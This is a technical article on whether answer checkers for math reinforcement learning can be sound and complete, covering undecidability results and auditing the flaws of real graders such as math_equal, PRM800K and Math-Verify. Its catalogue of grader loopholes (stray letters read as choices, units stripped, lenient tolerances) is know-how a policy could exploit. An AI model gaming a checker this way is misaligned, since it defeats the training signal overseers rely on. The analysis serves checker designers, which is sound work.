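Some answers are sets or conditions, such as the interval (−√2, √2) or "x² < 2". A program can compare answers like these with certainty. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem shows that a program can decide any statement about real numbers that combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

The method removes "for all" and "there exists" one variable at a time. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer contains x. Once no variables remain, the statement is only about particular numbers, and arithmetic shows whether it is true. To compare the two answers above, a checker would decide whether, for every x, x² < 2 holds exactly when −√2 < x < √2, with √2 defined as the positive y for which y² = 2.

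The same method also works for roots and absolute values, since |u| is the nonnegative y for which y² = u². The absolute value, which critics of Richardson's theorem objected to, therefore makes equality undecidable only when combined with something else, such as sine.

Tarski's procedure was far too slow for interesting problems. Current software usually uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into regions where the signs of the polynomials don't change. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so it suits answers with few parameters.

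### Constants with exponentials and logarithms

The constant problem is to decide whether an expression built from constants equals zero. In the encyclopedia entry *Constant Problem*, Weisstein describes it as unsolved and very difficult, and adds that it becomes undecidable if the expression contains a function such as sine. The claim about undecidability is true of functions of a variable, which Richardson's theorem covers, but the sine of a fixed number is no harder than an exponential, since sin 1 = (eⁱ − e⁻ⁱ)/(2i).

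Number theorists have settled several parts of the constant problem. The survey *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, lists three classical theorems that help. These theorems rely on two notions of independence. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only when all the multipliers are zero. They are algebraically independent if they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

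- The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem (1885) concerns powers of e. If algebraic numbers α₁, …, αₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then their exponentials are algebraically independent. A program can therefore compare polynomial expressions in e and e^√2 as if these were two variables.
- The Gelfond–Schneider theorem (1934) concerns powers such as 2^√2. If α is algebraic and not 0 or 1, and β is algebraic and irrational, then α^β is not algebraic. So 2^√2 never equals a fraction or a surd.
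- Baker's theorem (1966) concerns sums of logarithms. If logarithms of algebraic numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then they remain independent, even together with the number 1, when the multipliers may be any algebraic numbers.

With Baker's theorem, a program can decide equality for a large share of the logarithmic answers in textbooks. To compare √2 ln 4 with √8 ln 2, it first replaces ln 4 with 2 ln 2. Both expressions are then multiples of ln 2, and their coefficients, 2√2 and √8, are equal.

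These theorems don't cover products of logarithms. Suppose two answers are polynomials in ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5. They are equal if their coefficients match and presumably unequal otherwise, in which case computing enough digits would show the difference. But nobody has proved that polynomials with different coefficients can't have the same value here, and if two did, a program comparing their digits would run forever.

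### Schanuel's conjecture

Stephen Schanuel proposed a statement in the 1960s that would exclude such accidents. If complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then the 2k numbers

$$\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k,\ e^{\beta_1},\dots,e^{\beta_k}$$

include k that are algebraically independent. For ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5, the list is ln 2, ln 3, ln 5, 2, 3, 5. The last three numbers are algebraic, so the three independent ones must be the logarithms. No polynomial coincidence between them is then possible.

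The conjecture, applied to β₁ = 1 and β₂ = iπ, also implies that e and π are algebraically independent. Mathematicians don't even know whether e + π is irrational, according to nLab's *Schanuel's conjecture*. Karimov and colleagues report that leading number theorists of the 1970s already considered the conjecture very likely true and extremely hard to prove. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) still describes it as "widely open".

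### Richardson's procedure for recognizing zero

Richardson later worked on a procedure for the constant problem. To compare ln 12 with 2 ln 2 + ln 3, for example, a checker can test whether E = ln 12 − 2 ln 2 − ln 3 is zero. The version that Karimov and colleagues describe runs two searches in parallel.

One search computes E to more and more digits with guaranteed error bounds, and stops with the verdict "not zero" as soon as the bounds exclude zero. Here the bounds never exclude zero, so the search never stops.

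The other search tries to simplify E by finding relations among its logarithms and exponents:

1. It looks for integers, not all zero, that make a combination of these numbers vanish. The values ln 2 ≈ 0.6931, ln 3 ≈ 1.0986 and ln 12 ≈ 2.4849 suggest that ln 12 − 2 ln 2 − ln 3 = 0. Practical algorithms can find such candidates quickly, or establish that no relation exists with coefficients below a certain size.
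2. It tries to prove the candidate, because matching digits are not a proof. Taking the exponential of the combination gives 12 · 2⁻² · 3⁻¹, which is exactly 1. A number whose exponential is 1 must be a multiple of 2πi, and the nonzero multiples all have size at least 6.28. The digits already show that the combination is smaller than 1, so it must be zero.
3. It uses the relation to eliminate a logarithm. Replacing ln 12 with 2 ln 2 + ln 3 turns E into (2 ln 2 + ln 3) − 2 ln 2 − ln 3.
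4. It treats the remaining logarithms as variables and checks whether the expression cancels. Here it does, so the procedure stops with the verdict "zero".

In this example, the relation the search finds is the whole of E, but in longer expressions it may involve only a small part of the expression. Each replacement removes one logarithm or exponential, so there can be only finitely many replacements.

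Both verdicts come with a proof, so they are correct whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture only guarantees that the procedure stops. If no relations are left to find and the expression doesn't cancel, the conjecture implies that its value isn't zero, so computing enough digits will eventually show that it isn't. If a relation is left, the conjecture implies that a proof of the required kind exists.

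Richardson's *How to recognize zero?* (1997) proves that his procedure always stops unless the problem contains a counterexample to the conjecture. Besides explicit formulas, the procedure accepts numbers defined as isolated, nonsingular solutions of systems of polynomial and exponential equations, such as the solution of eˣ = −x, which is about −0.567. Nonsingular means roughly that the graphs of the equations cross at the solution without being tangent. A checker built on this procedure would be sound for such constants, and it would be complete if it had unlimited time and the conjecture held.

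### The real numbers with the exponential function

Tarski had asked whether his decision procedure could be extended to include the exponential function. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that it could if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. A program could then decide statements such as "eˣ ≥ 1 + x for every x", or determine whether two formulas with exponentials agree on an interval. It would also handle logarithms, since ln u is the y for which eʸ = u.

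Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, simplified this result, again assuming the conjecture. They showed that a short description of the exponential function is enough to prove or disprove every such statement. Its main axioms are that the function equals its own derivative and that every bounded, nonempty set of numbers that a formula can define has a least upper bound. In principle, a program could list all proofs from these axioms until it found one of the statement or of its negation. This shows that the question is decidable, but the method is impractical for a checker.

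Macintyre and Wilkie also identified exactly what their result requires, a conjecture that appears weaker than the full one. Given a system of equations with exponentials and another expression F, the weaker conjecture is that a program can compute a number η such that, at every nonsingular solution of the system, F is either exactly zero or larger than 1/η in absolute value. This is the same kind of gap that separated 99 − 70√2 from zero. A checker could then compute F to within 1/(3η) and determine whether it is zero. Such an η always exists, because the system has only finitely many nonsingular solutions, but no one has proved that a program can compute it.

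### Formulas with sine

Adding sine on the whole real line makes Tarski's problem undecidable, but equality between two formulas can still be easier to decide than other questions. Deciding whether two elementary functions agree near a given point reduces to the constant problem, which a program can solve if Schanuel's conjecture holds. The functions in Richardson's class E are analytic, so two that agree near one point agree on the whole line. Equality in E is therefore decidable if the conjecture holds, although no program can decide whether a function in E is ever negative. This argument fails for formulas with absolute values because the absolute value function isn't analytic.

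For a smaller class of formulas, no conjecture is necessary. Laczkovich considers polynomials with rational coefficients in x, sin x, cos x, sin(x²), cos(x²) and so on, with no sine inside another. A program replaces the square of each cosine with 1 minus the square of the corresponding sine until no cosine has an exponent above 1. For example, cos⁴x − sin⁴x becomes 1 − 2 sin²x. Laczkovich proves that the result is unique, so it is a canonical form and equality in this class is decidable.

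The proof uses the fact that, as k runs through the whole numbers, the angles k, k², …, kⁿ come arbitrarily close to every combination of n angles, ignoring full turns. An identity between their sines and cosines that holds for every k must therefore hold for any n angles, chosen independently, and all such identities follow from sin² + cos² = 1.

Deciding whether a formula has a root is harder, but a checker must do it when the reference answer is "no real solutions". If Schanuel's conjecture holds, a program can decide whether a formula in this class has a root in a given interval with rational endpoints. If x appears only inside sines and cosines, the program can also do this for the whole real line. Laczkovich starts from an earlier algorithm that checks whether such a formula takes positive or negative values. If it takes both, it has a root. If it never changes sign, its graph could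 still touch zero without crossing. The conjecture implies that, once the formula has been split into irreducible factors, this can happen only at an algebraic root, and a separate test finds those.

When x also appears outside the sines, even the conjecture may be too weak for the whole line. Laczkovich's example is the question whether

$$(x^2+1)(2+\cos x+\cos x^2)-1$$

is ever negative. The expression 2 + cos x + cos x² comes arbitrarily close to zero as x grows, but it isn't clear whether it ever drops below 1/(x² + 1). Laczkovich expects that answering questions of this type would take very strong results about how closely fractions can approximate real numbers.

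### Solution families and unevaluated sums

A trigonometric equation often has infinitely many solutions, which different books write in different ways. The solutions of sin x = 1/2 can be written as π/6 + 2πk and 5π/6 + 2πk, or as (−1)ᵏπ/6 + πk, for all integers k. To compare the two forms, a program can list the solutions each gives in one full period. Both lists contain only π/6 and 5π/6, so the forms are equivalent. This works for any finite number of families of solutions whose starting points and steps are rational multiples of π.

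The comparison can be undecidable when the answers contain polynomials in several integer parameters. The proof of Richardson's theorem uses a polynomial p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) that has an integer root exactly when program a halts. One answer might be "all values of p² for integer x₁, …, xₙ", and another "all those values, and 0". They describe the same set exactly when program a halts.

Sums show a similar range. A program can simply evaluate a finite sum of fractions. If the upper limit is a variable n, it can often use induction. For example, 1² + 2² + ⋯ + n² and n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 both equal 1 at n = 1, and both increase by n² when the limit goes from n − 1 to n. Infinite sums can encode the halting problem, though. Let ⌊u⌋ be the largest integer not exceeding u, and consider

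$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_n\in\mathbb Z}\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1+p(a,x_1,\dots,x_n)^2}\right\rfloor 2^{-(x_1^2+\cdots+x_n^2)}$$

The rounded fraction is 1 where p is zero and 0 everywhere else. The sum is therefore zero exactly when program a never halts.

The table sorts common types of answer by the strongest result available, ignoring running time.

| Answer type | Decidable | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | Undecidable or not known to be decidable |
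|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | All | | |
| Fraction | All | | |
| Surd | All | | |
| Logarithmic constant | Sums of logarithms of algebraic numbers with algebraic coefficients, such as √2 ln 4 | Products and nested logarithms, such as ln 2 · ln 3 | |
| Formula with parameters | Polynomials and their quotients, roots and absolute values; polynomials in x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ | Formulas with real exponentials and logarithms; functions in Richardson's class E | Sine combined freely with absolute values |
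| Interval | Endpoints that are fractions or surds | Endpoints with exponentials and logarithms | Endpoints given as general infinite sums |
| Solution family | Finite lists of surds; families such as π/6 + 2πk | Finite lists of constants with exponentials and logarithms | Polynomials in several integer parameters |
| Unevaluated sum | Finite sums of fractions or surds; sums of polynomial terms up to n | Finite sums of constants with exponentials and logarithms | General infinite sums |

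## Does undecidability force a checker to accept wrong answers?

Undecidability does not force a checker to accept wrong answers. On Richardson's class E⁺, which is E with the absolute value added, every checker that always returns a verdict makes mistakes, but a designer can ensure that all of them are rejections of right answers.

### A pair that defeats any given checker

Richardson's proof supplies, for every program a, an expression A_a that equals its own absolute value for all x exactly when program a never halts. With these expressions one can construct, for any checker C that always accepts or rejects, a pair that C gets wrong. Consider a program q that does the following:

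1. It writes out the expressions A_q and |A_q|.
2. It runs C with |A_q| as the reference answer and A_q as the submitted answer.
3. If C accepts, q halts. If C rejects, q enters an endless loop.

Program q uses its own number in step 1. It can do this because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code.

If C accepts the pair, q halts, so A_q is negative somewhere, the two expressions differ, and C has produced a false positive. If C rejects the pair, q runs forever, so the expressions are equal and C has produced a false negative. Therefore, no checker for E⁺ can be sound, complete and always halting. Adding the pair to a list of exceptions doesn't help, because the amended checker is a different program with its own q.

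*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same method against a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. For any gatekeeper that never clears an unsafe program, one can compute from its code a safe program that it fails to clear, and this program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the gatekeeper's code. The expression A_q is similarly long because it contains the number q, which would have about 2.4 million digits if the checker's code took up one megabyte. A model is therefore very unlikely to write A_q as an answer.

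### Accepting only on proof

A checker can be sound and always halt if it accepts an answer only when it finds a proof within a time limit, and rejects it otherwise. Given expressions A and B, the checker can go through all strings of symbols in order of length and test whether each is a valid proof of A = B from fixed axioms, such as those of ZFC. Testing a proof is mechanical, since every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. This search would be too slow to use, so a practical version would apply known identities instead.

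The functions L₃ and |L₃| from Richardson's proof are equal because L₃ is never below 4/3, which can be shown in a few lines. A checker that accepts only proven equalities will reject this right answer if it doesn't find the proof within its time limit. L₄ and |L₄| differ at x = 2, so no proof of their equality exists, and the checker will reject the pair however long it searches.

A longer time limit can thus remove false negatives without creating false positives, if the axioms prove only true statements and the program has no bugs. Some false negatives remain under any limit, because ZFC cannot prove every true identity in E⁺.

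### Rejecting only on a proven difference

A complete checker that always halts rejects only if it can prove that the expressions differ. It uses interval evaluation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on an expression's value. In round n, it evaluates both expressions at every fraction k/n between −n and n, keeping n decimal places. It rejects as soon as it finds a point where the two intervals don't overlap. If it reaches its time limit first, it accepts.

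Round 2 is enough to distinguish L₄ from |L₄|. It includes x = 2 and uses the bounds 3.14 and 3.15 for π. The term 20 sin²(2π) lies between 0 and 0.006, so L₄(2) is between −2 and −1.994, while |L₄(2)| is between 1.994 and 2. These intervals don't overlap, so the checker rejects the answer. It can never reject a right answer, because intervals that contain the same number always overlap.

Its false positives are easy to construct. If c = 10¹⁰⁰, then |c − x| and c − x agree until x exceeds c, but round n only reaches x = n, so the checker times out and accepts. Testing x = c + 1 would catch this pair, but by the argument with q, no choice of points catches every unequal pair within a time limit.

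Constants can cause the same error. *Calcium* (2020), a paper on exact computation with real and complex numbers, points out that telling nested exponentials apart numerically can take extremely high precision. Its example is exp(−e^(−e^N)), which never equals 1. At N = 10, it differs from 1 only after more than 9,500 decimal places. Asymptotic methods can settle such cases without computing all those digits.

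### Why difference is easier to confirm than equality

If two functions in E⁺ differ at some real number, they also differ at nearby fractions, because they are continuous. The rounds described above test every fraction repeatedly, with ever narrower intervals, so without a time limit the search eventually separates any unequal pair. Inequality in E⁺ is therefore semi-decidable, but equality is not. If it were, a program could search for a proof of equality and a proof of difference in parallel, and exactly one search would succeed. Equality would then be decidable, which contradicts Richardson's theorem.

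Even without a time limit, no checker can be both sound and complete in the sense of accepting exactly the right answers, because such a program would make equality semi-decidable, which it is not. Without a time limit, the interval search rejects every wrong answer and runs forever on every right one. A designer can therefore have any two of soundness, completeness and guaranteed halting only if a checker that may run forever counts as complete when it never rejects a right answer. Running the proof search alongside the interval search lets the checker also accept right answers that have proofs.

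Constants are easier in this respect, because Richardson's procedure for them has all three properties if Schanuel's conjecture is true. But according to *Calcium*, apparently nobody has fully implemented it.

The asymmetry also appears in classes without sines. Primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those a program can compute using only loops that repeat a number of times known in advance, so the program always halts. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) classifies as semi-decidable the question of whether two such functions agree on at least one input. Deciding whether they agree on every input is as hard as deciding whether a program never halts.

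### Simple reference answers do not help

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by keeping reference answers simple. But an answer equals a fixed reference g exactly when the answer minus g is zero everywhere, so the policy's side of the comparison is enough to make it undecidable. The function σ that Poonen uses for integrals, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for inputs above 1, gives an explicit family of answers:

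$$S_a(x)=g(x)+\sigma(-A_a(x))$$

If program a never halts, the extra term is zero and S_a equals g. If program a halts, S_a exceeds g by exactly 1 on some interval. A checker that correctly classified all these answers would solve the halting problem, even if g were x² or 0.

A tolerance of 0.02 doesn't affect the argument, because S_a is either exactly right everywhere or wrong by 1 on an interval. Multiplying σ by 1,000 would make the error 1,000.

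The argument requires answers that contain a variable. If the reference answer is a number and the checker rejects any answer with a variable in it, only constant expressions remain, and nobody has proved that equivalence is undecidable for those.

### Answers of limited length

Training set-ups cap the length of a model's response, so only finitely many answers are possible. A finite table could list the correct verdict for each, so undecidability seems irrelevant.

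Amer, Kinczel and Long (*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, 2026) consider the same situation for guards, which are programs that block or pass a language model's outputs according to a fixed rule. They agree that an exact guard exists for every length limit, because any finite set is decidable.

For E⁺, a single number can replace the table. The interval search eventually separates every unequal pair, and there are only finitely many pairs of at most n characters. Let R(n) be the number of rounds needed to separate all the unequal pairs among them. A checker that runs R(n) rounds and accepts any pair not yet separated is right about every pair up to that length.

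No program can compute R(n), or any upper bound on it, for every n. Such a program would let a checker decide equality in all of E⁺. The checker would measure a pair's length, compute the bound, run that many rounds, and accept if no round had separated the expressions. Amer and colleagues prove more generally that, for an undecidable rule, no algorithm turns a length limit into the matching exact guard.

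A designer needs only one length limit, so a high enough guess at R(n) would do, but someone would have to know that it was high enough. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. If this is program h, A_h equals |A_h| exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have not proved the conjecture, and they have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. If the length limit admits this pair, nobody can currently fill in its entry in the table. The table would also be unmanageably large, since there are more than 10¹⁹⁷ strings of 100 keyboard characters.

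None of this makes short answers hard to check. A_h is much longer than an ordinary exam answer, and known methods may well be able to check nearly every answer that fits on one line.

Limiting a program's running time also makes questions about it decidable without making them easy. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs, even though their length grows only with the logarithm of T.

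*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a broader claim, that no verification framework can be sound, complete and fast (running in time polynomial in the size of the input), even in bounded settings. For the bounded case, the paper relies on PSPACE-hardness, meaning the problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This rules out fast methods only if some of those problems need more than polynomial time, which most researchers expect but nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle's bound doesn't depend on that assumption.

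### Average error

Amer and colleagues prove that if a rule is undecidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many outputs that it should pass. A sound checker for E⁺ that always halts therefore has infinitely many false negatives, but they can still be rare in practice.

Suppose a policy draws its answers from a fixed distribution. For any δ > 0, some finite set U contains the answer with probability greater than 1 − δ. A checker that accepts the right answers in U and rejects everything else never accepts a wrong answer, and the probability that the policy writes a right answer and the checker rejects it is less than δ. So undecidability sets no positive minimum on the average error, although this argument gives no general method for finding which answers in U are right.

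In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from deliberately constructed programs rather than typical ones.

Random testing doesn't eliminate the hard cases. Amer and colleagues show that for every randomized guard that always halts, there is some output on which it is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Testing at random points works for polynomials because the degree limits the number of roots, but a function in E⁺ can be zero on a whole interval without being zero everywhere.

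An average over a fixed distribution is also a weak guarantee in training, because the policy's answers change in response to the rewards. Amer and colleagues make a similar point about adversaries, who can cause large losses by choosing the outputs that a usually accurate guard gets wrong. A sound guard lets no forbidden output through, whatever the adversary chooses. Similarly, a sound checker would never accept a wrong answer, however much the policy's answers changed.

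### Does an adversary always have another trick?

In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) train two models against each other. The generator receives a program P and must write a program Q that behaves differently on at least one input, and supply that input. The evaluator sees P and Q and must find such an input. Running both programs on a proposed input shows whether they behave differently.

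The paper first considers a version in which the evaluator must decide whether P and Q are equivalent. No perfect evaluator exists, so the generator can in principle always find new ways to fool it, which the paper calls a "full-employment theorem". But the evaluator's errors need not include accepting a false equivalence. If it declares programs equivalent only when it has a proof, it can err only by treating equivalent programs as different. A policy that fooled a sound answer checker in this way would be writing correct answers that earn no reward.

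In the game, P and Q always differ, but Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no program can always find an input on which they differ. If both programs halt with different outputs on some input, a search can find such an input by running them on more and more inputs for longer and longer. The hard case is when, on every input where they differ, one program halts and the other runs forever.

Functions in E⁺ have a computable value at every fraction, so this hard case cannot arise for them. For any wrong answer, a search can eventually find a point where it differs from the reference. Division causes a similar difficulty, because A/A and 1 differ only where A is exactly zero, and computing more digits of A never confirms that it is zero.

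The distinction also limits the paper's statement that inequivalence is semi-decidable. The statement is true for programs that always halt, and in the game, where the test harness treats a timeout as an output, but it is not true for programs in general.

The generator doesn't need to control both programs. For any program P that returns different values on two inputs, the paper constructs a program Q that runs the evaluator and uses its verdict to choose Q's output. The paper calls this construction unwieldy in practice. A simpler trick doesn't rely on undecidability. Q can behave exactly like P except on inputs with a particular SHA-3 hash, a digital fingerprint that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. An exhaustive search would in principle find such an input, but it would take longer than the age of the universe.

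The generator in the experiments used a simpler method, typically introducing small bugs in edge cases, for instance by deleting one line that resets a running total. Before any training, an evaluator based on GPT-4o mini solved 76% of the puzzles built from the training programs, and one round of training raised this to 87%. The generator was still improving when the budget ran out, so these figures don't show how well a stronger one could do.

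The paper argues that its verifier stays sound however strong the players become, because it runs the programs. But the paper also reports that an earlier version of the test harness compared outputs by whether they were the same object in Python's memory, not by whether they had the same value, and let through inputs that were invalid for the original program. As a result, some of the training examples for one model contained pairs of programs that didn't differ on the stated input. Undecidability did not cause these false positives, because comparing two finished outputs is decidable.

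## How does a SymPy-backed checker reach its verdict?

Most checkers in everyday use run several tests in a row, from string comparison to symbolic algebra, and usually accept an answer as soon as one test succeeds. Programmers call this a cascade. It doesn't need a proof of equality to accept an answer or a proof of difference to reject one. Each test recovers some right answers that the others miss. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) puts the gain from symbolic comparison alone at about 18 percentage points for one small model on a set of 500 problems. But a wrong answer also has to pass only one test, so a single unsound test makes the whole cascade unsound.

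Three implementations show how much the details vary. OpenAI published the PRM800K grader in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on individual solution steps. Alibaba's Qwen team used the function `math_equal` to evaluate its Qwen2.5-Math models. The function borrows from the PRM800K grader and other sources, according to the header of the copy in inclusionAI's training framework, AReaL. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* adapts the Qwen code for another training framework, so code written to evaluate models is now also used to reward them during training.

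The third is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a package with numbered releases. Its README from around August 2025 describes version 0.8.0, and piwheels' release list, *math-verify*, dates version 0.9.0 to January 2026. The other two are single, unversioned files that people copy and edit, so two projects that both use "the Qwen grader" may reach different verdicts.

### From a response to an expression

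The checker first has to find the answer. The reward code in PyTorch's TorchRL library, *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, takes the text between two answer tags, so a right answer without tags is a false negative. A wrong answer inside the tags still earns a reward of 0.1. Math-Verify searches with patterns, from the most specific to the most general. For each pattern, it starts with the last match and returns the first one it can convert to a SymPy expression. If the conversion fails for the policy's final answer, Math-Verify may compare an earlier expression from the solution instead, which can cause a false positive or a false negative.

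Multiple-choice answers are especially easy to misread. If the reference answer is a letter from A to E, `math_equal` capitalizes the submitted answer and takes the last of those letters that appears as a separate word. It therefore reads the "a" in "It is a rhombus" as choice A and accepts the answer when the reference is A. Hugging Face advises against combining its own letter search with other patterns, because the search often picks up stray letters in the text.

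Most checkers next normalise the answers before parsing them. This step can cause false negatives if it changes too little and false positives if it changes too much. The PRM800K grader deletes percent signs, degree signs and the names of common units, so it accepts "2 hours" for "2 minutes". It also deletes the single characters ² and ³, presumably to remove cm² and cm³, so it accepts x² for x. Math-Verify likewise reads 10 cm as 10.

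Pairs and intervals need separate rules. When both answers are in round or square brackets, `math_equal` compares the comma-separated parts and ignores the type of bracket, so it accepts the closed interval [0, 1] when the correct answer is the open interval (0, 1). The PRM800K grader rejects this answer because it requires the outer brackets to match.

The checker then parses the LaTeX string into a SymPy expression. Parsing failures mostly cause false negatives, because the checker can't test an unparsed string for algebraic equivalence. To avoid these failures, `math_equal` tries three parsers in turn and keeps the raw string if all three fail. Math-Verify repairs some malformed fractions and roots, but Hugging Face recommends switching this off when the verdict serves as a reward, because the policy should have to write valid LaTeX. SymPy's documentation warns against passing untrusted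 strings to its parser, which can execute code. PrairieLearn's *SymPy* describes how that assessment platform inspects the structure of each answer before converting it.

### Comparing numbers

If both answers are ordinary numerals, `math_equal` deletes any commas and compares the values with a relative tolerance. It treats a and b as equal if

$$|a-b|\le 10^{-4}\cdot\max(|a|,|b|)$$

The permitted error grows with the size of the numbers. For a reference answer of 10,000, it is about 1, so 10,001 passes, as Xin found with a cascade that uses the same tolerance. For a reference answer of 0, only 0 passes. The choice of tolerance significantly affects results, according to a comment in inclusionAI's copy.

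The function also compares the answer with the reference divided by 100 and with the reference multiplied by 100, in case one of them is a percentage. It therefore accepts 50 for 0.5 even if the problem doesn't involve percentages. Because it deletes every comma, it accepts the list "1,2" for the number 12. If none of the numerical comparisons succeeds, `math_equal` rejects the answer without trying symbolic algebra, which would be unlikely to help with two numerals.

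Edited copies can be much more lenient. One adaptation for another family of models rounds every number below 1 to two significant digits before comparing. The rule was probably meant for small decimals, but all negative numbers are below 1, so this version accepts −1234 when the correct answer is −1200.

Math-Verify rounds decimals instead of using a relative tolerance. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper around the package, sets the rounding to six decimal places and the numerical precision to 15 digits by default. At six places, 0.333333 matches 1/3. Rounding has an odd effect near the boundary between two rounded values:

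- 0.1234556 and 0.1234564 both round to 0.123456, so they match although they differ by 0.0000008.
- 0.1234564 and 0.1234566 round to 0.123456 and 0.123457, so they don't match although they differ by only 0.0000002.

Comparing answers to a fixed number of decimal places is also strict for large numbers and loose for tiny ones. It distinguishes 10,001 from 10,000, but not 0.0000003 from 0.

The PRM800K grader has no general numerical tolerance, but it replaces any decimal within 10⁻⁷ of a whole number with that whole number. It is otherwise strict about form. If both answers are fractions, they must match as strings, so it rejects 12/36 for 1/3. If the reference answer is an integer, the submitted answer must also be one after normalisation. This rule rejects "17 × 23" as an answer to "What is 17 × 23?", whereas `math_equal` would accept it for 391. The two expressions are equivalent, so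 accepting it would not be a false positive, but it would reward a policy for copying the question.

The integer rule also has the side effect of rejecting "2 million" when the reference answer is 2,000,000. The grader changes "2 million" to "2 *10^6" during normalisation, and that isn't written as an integer.

### SymPy's equality tests

A checker usually passes answers that aren't plain numerals to SymPy. Isaac Physics' *Marking Maths, Part 2* mentions Richardson's theorem, then describes a system that still uses SymPy to mark students' answers. SymPy has four relevant tests, which handle undecided cases differently.

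| Test | If it establishes equality | If it establishes a difference | If it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A == B` | True | Never attempts this | False |
| `simplify(A - B)` | 0 | May return a nonzero number | Another expression |
| `A.equals(B)` | True | False | None |
| `(A - B).is_zero` | True | False | None |

SymPy's double equals sign compares only structure, but it returns true for a + b and b + a because SymPy puts the terms of a sum in a standard order.

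The function `simplify` tries a collection of rewriting methods and returns the expression it rates as simplest. If it reduces the difference to 0, the checker accepts. If it returns a formula instead, that formula might still equal zero everywhere, in which case a checker that tests only whether the result is 0 gives a false negative. A result of 0 can also be misleading if simplification cancels a factor that is zero at some point.

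The property `is_zero` works from an expression's structure and any assumptions about its symbols, without extensive rewriting. If x is declared real, for example, `is_zero` returns False for x² + 1, because the expression is always positive. For (x + 1)² − x² − 2x − 1, it returns None, although expanding the square would show that the expression is zero.

The method `equals` combines symbolic and numerical tests:

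1. It compares the structures and returns True if they are the same.
2. It simplifies the difference and returns True if the result is 0.
3. If the difference contains variables, it substitutes 0, 1, a random real number between −1 and 1, and a random complex number. If the results show that the difference isn't constant, it can't be zero everywhere, and the method returns False.
4. If the difference contains no variables, it computes digits. If they show that the value isn't zero, the method returns False. If the value looks like zero, the method tries to prove it, for instance by finding the minimal polynomial of a surd.
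5. If all of this fails, it returns None.

The `equals` method uses sample points only to find differences. It returns True only after confirming equality symbolically, and even then the simplification it relies on can ignore exceptional points.

Complex sample points can also make `equals` reject equalities that hold only for real numbers. The functions L₃ and |L₃| from Richardson's proof agree at every real x but generally not at complex values, so `equals` should return False for this pair. SymPy's *Best Practices* explains that a programmer can attach assumptions to a symbol, such as that it is positive. But a checker that reads x from a string usually attaches none, even when the problem specifies that x is real. Čertík (2015) argued in *Equivalence test* that users should be able to specify the range from which such numerical tests draw their points.

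Python conditions treat None like False, so `math_equal` handles an "unknown" result from `equals` the same way as a "different" one. In both cases it then tries `simplify`, and if that doesn't return 0, it computes both values as ordinary floating-point numbers and compares them with the tolerance of 10⁻⁴. An answer can therefore pass even after `equals` has correctly returned False.

The PRM800K grader uses only `simplify`, and it leaves many expressions unevaluated. It joins the reference answer and the submitted answer into one expression, removes the words "sqrt" and "frac", and counts the distinct letters that remain. *math grader*, the documentation for one copy of the grader, describes this step. If more than two letters remain, the grader rejects the answer. Because sin(x) alone has four, the grader never uses `simplify` to compare two formulas with sines. It can compare polynomials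 and surds in up to two variables, which mostly belong to classes with an exact test, but it compares nearly everything in Richardson's class only as strings.

### Timeouts and exceptions

Because a call to `simplify` can take a very long time, `math_equal` can run the symbolic comparison in a separate process and reject the answer if the process hasn't finished after one second. This limit is off by default. Even when turned on, it covers only the last step of the cascade, not the comparison of equations or of coordinates in brackets. If the operating system kills the separate process, for example because it used too much memory, the main program waits indefinitely for its result.

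Math-Verify's documented time limit for symbolic comparison is five seconds. MathRubric, a reward component based on Math-Verify, also allows five seconds by default. CAMEL-AI's wrapper allows 30, though Math-Verify's own limit may stop the comparison sooner. A time limit makes the verdict depend on the computer's speed, so a busy machine may reject an answer that an idle one accepts.

The PRM800K grader has no time limit. It limits the number of letters in an expression and refuses exponents of two or more digits, perhaps to avoid huge powers. As a result, it rejects x · x⁹ when the reference answer is x¹⁰, without attempting the algebra. It also rejects an answer if parsing or simplification raises an exception.

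Exceptions rarely lead directly to acceptance. If one test in `math_equal` raises an exception, the function moves on to the next, and it rejects the answer if no test succeeds. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify returned a verdict on every input, but it rejected some right answers. If Math-Verify raises an exception, TorchRL deletes spaces and commas and compares the resulting strings. This comparison is usually strict, although deleting commas can make different answers match.

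The code around a checker can also cause errors. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), Math-Verify accepted 38.6% of right answers when called directly and 68.4% when called through the wrapper in verl, a popular training library.

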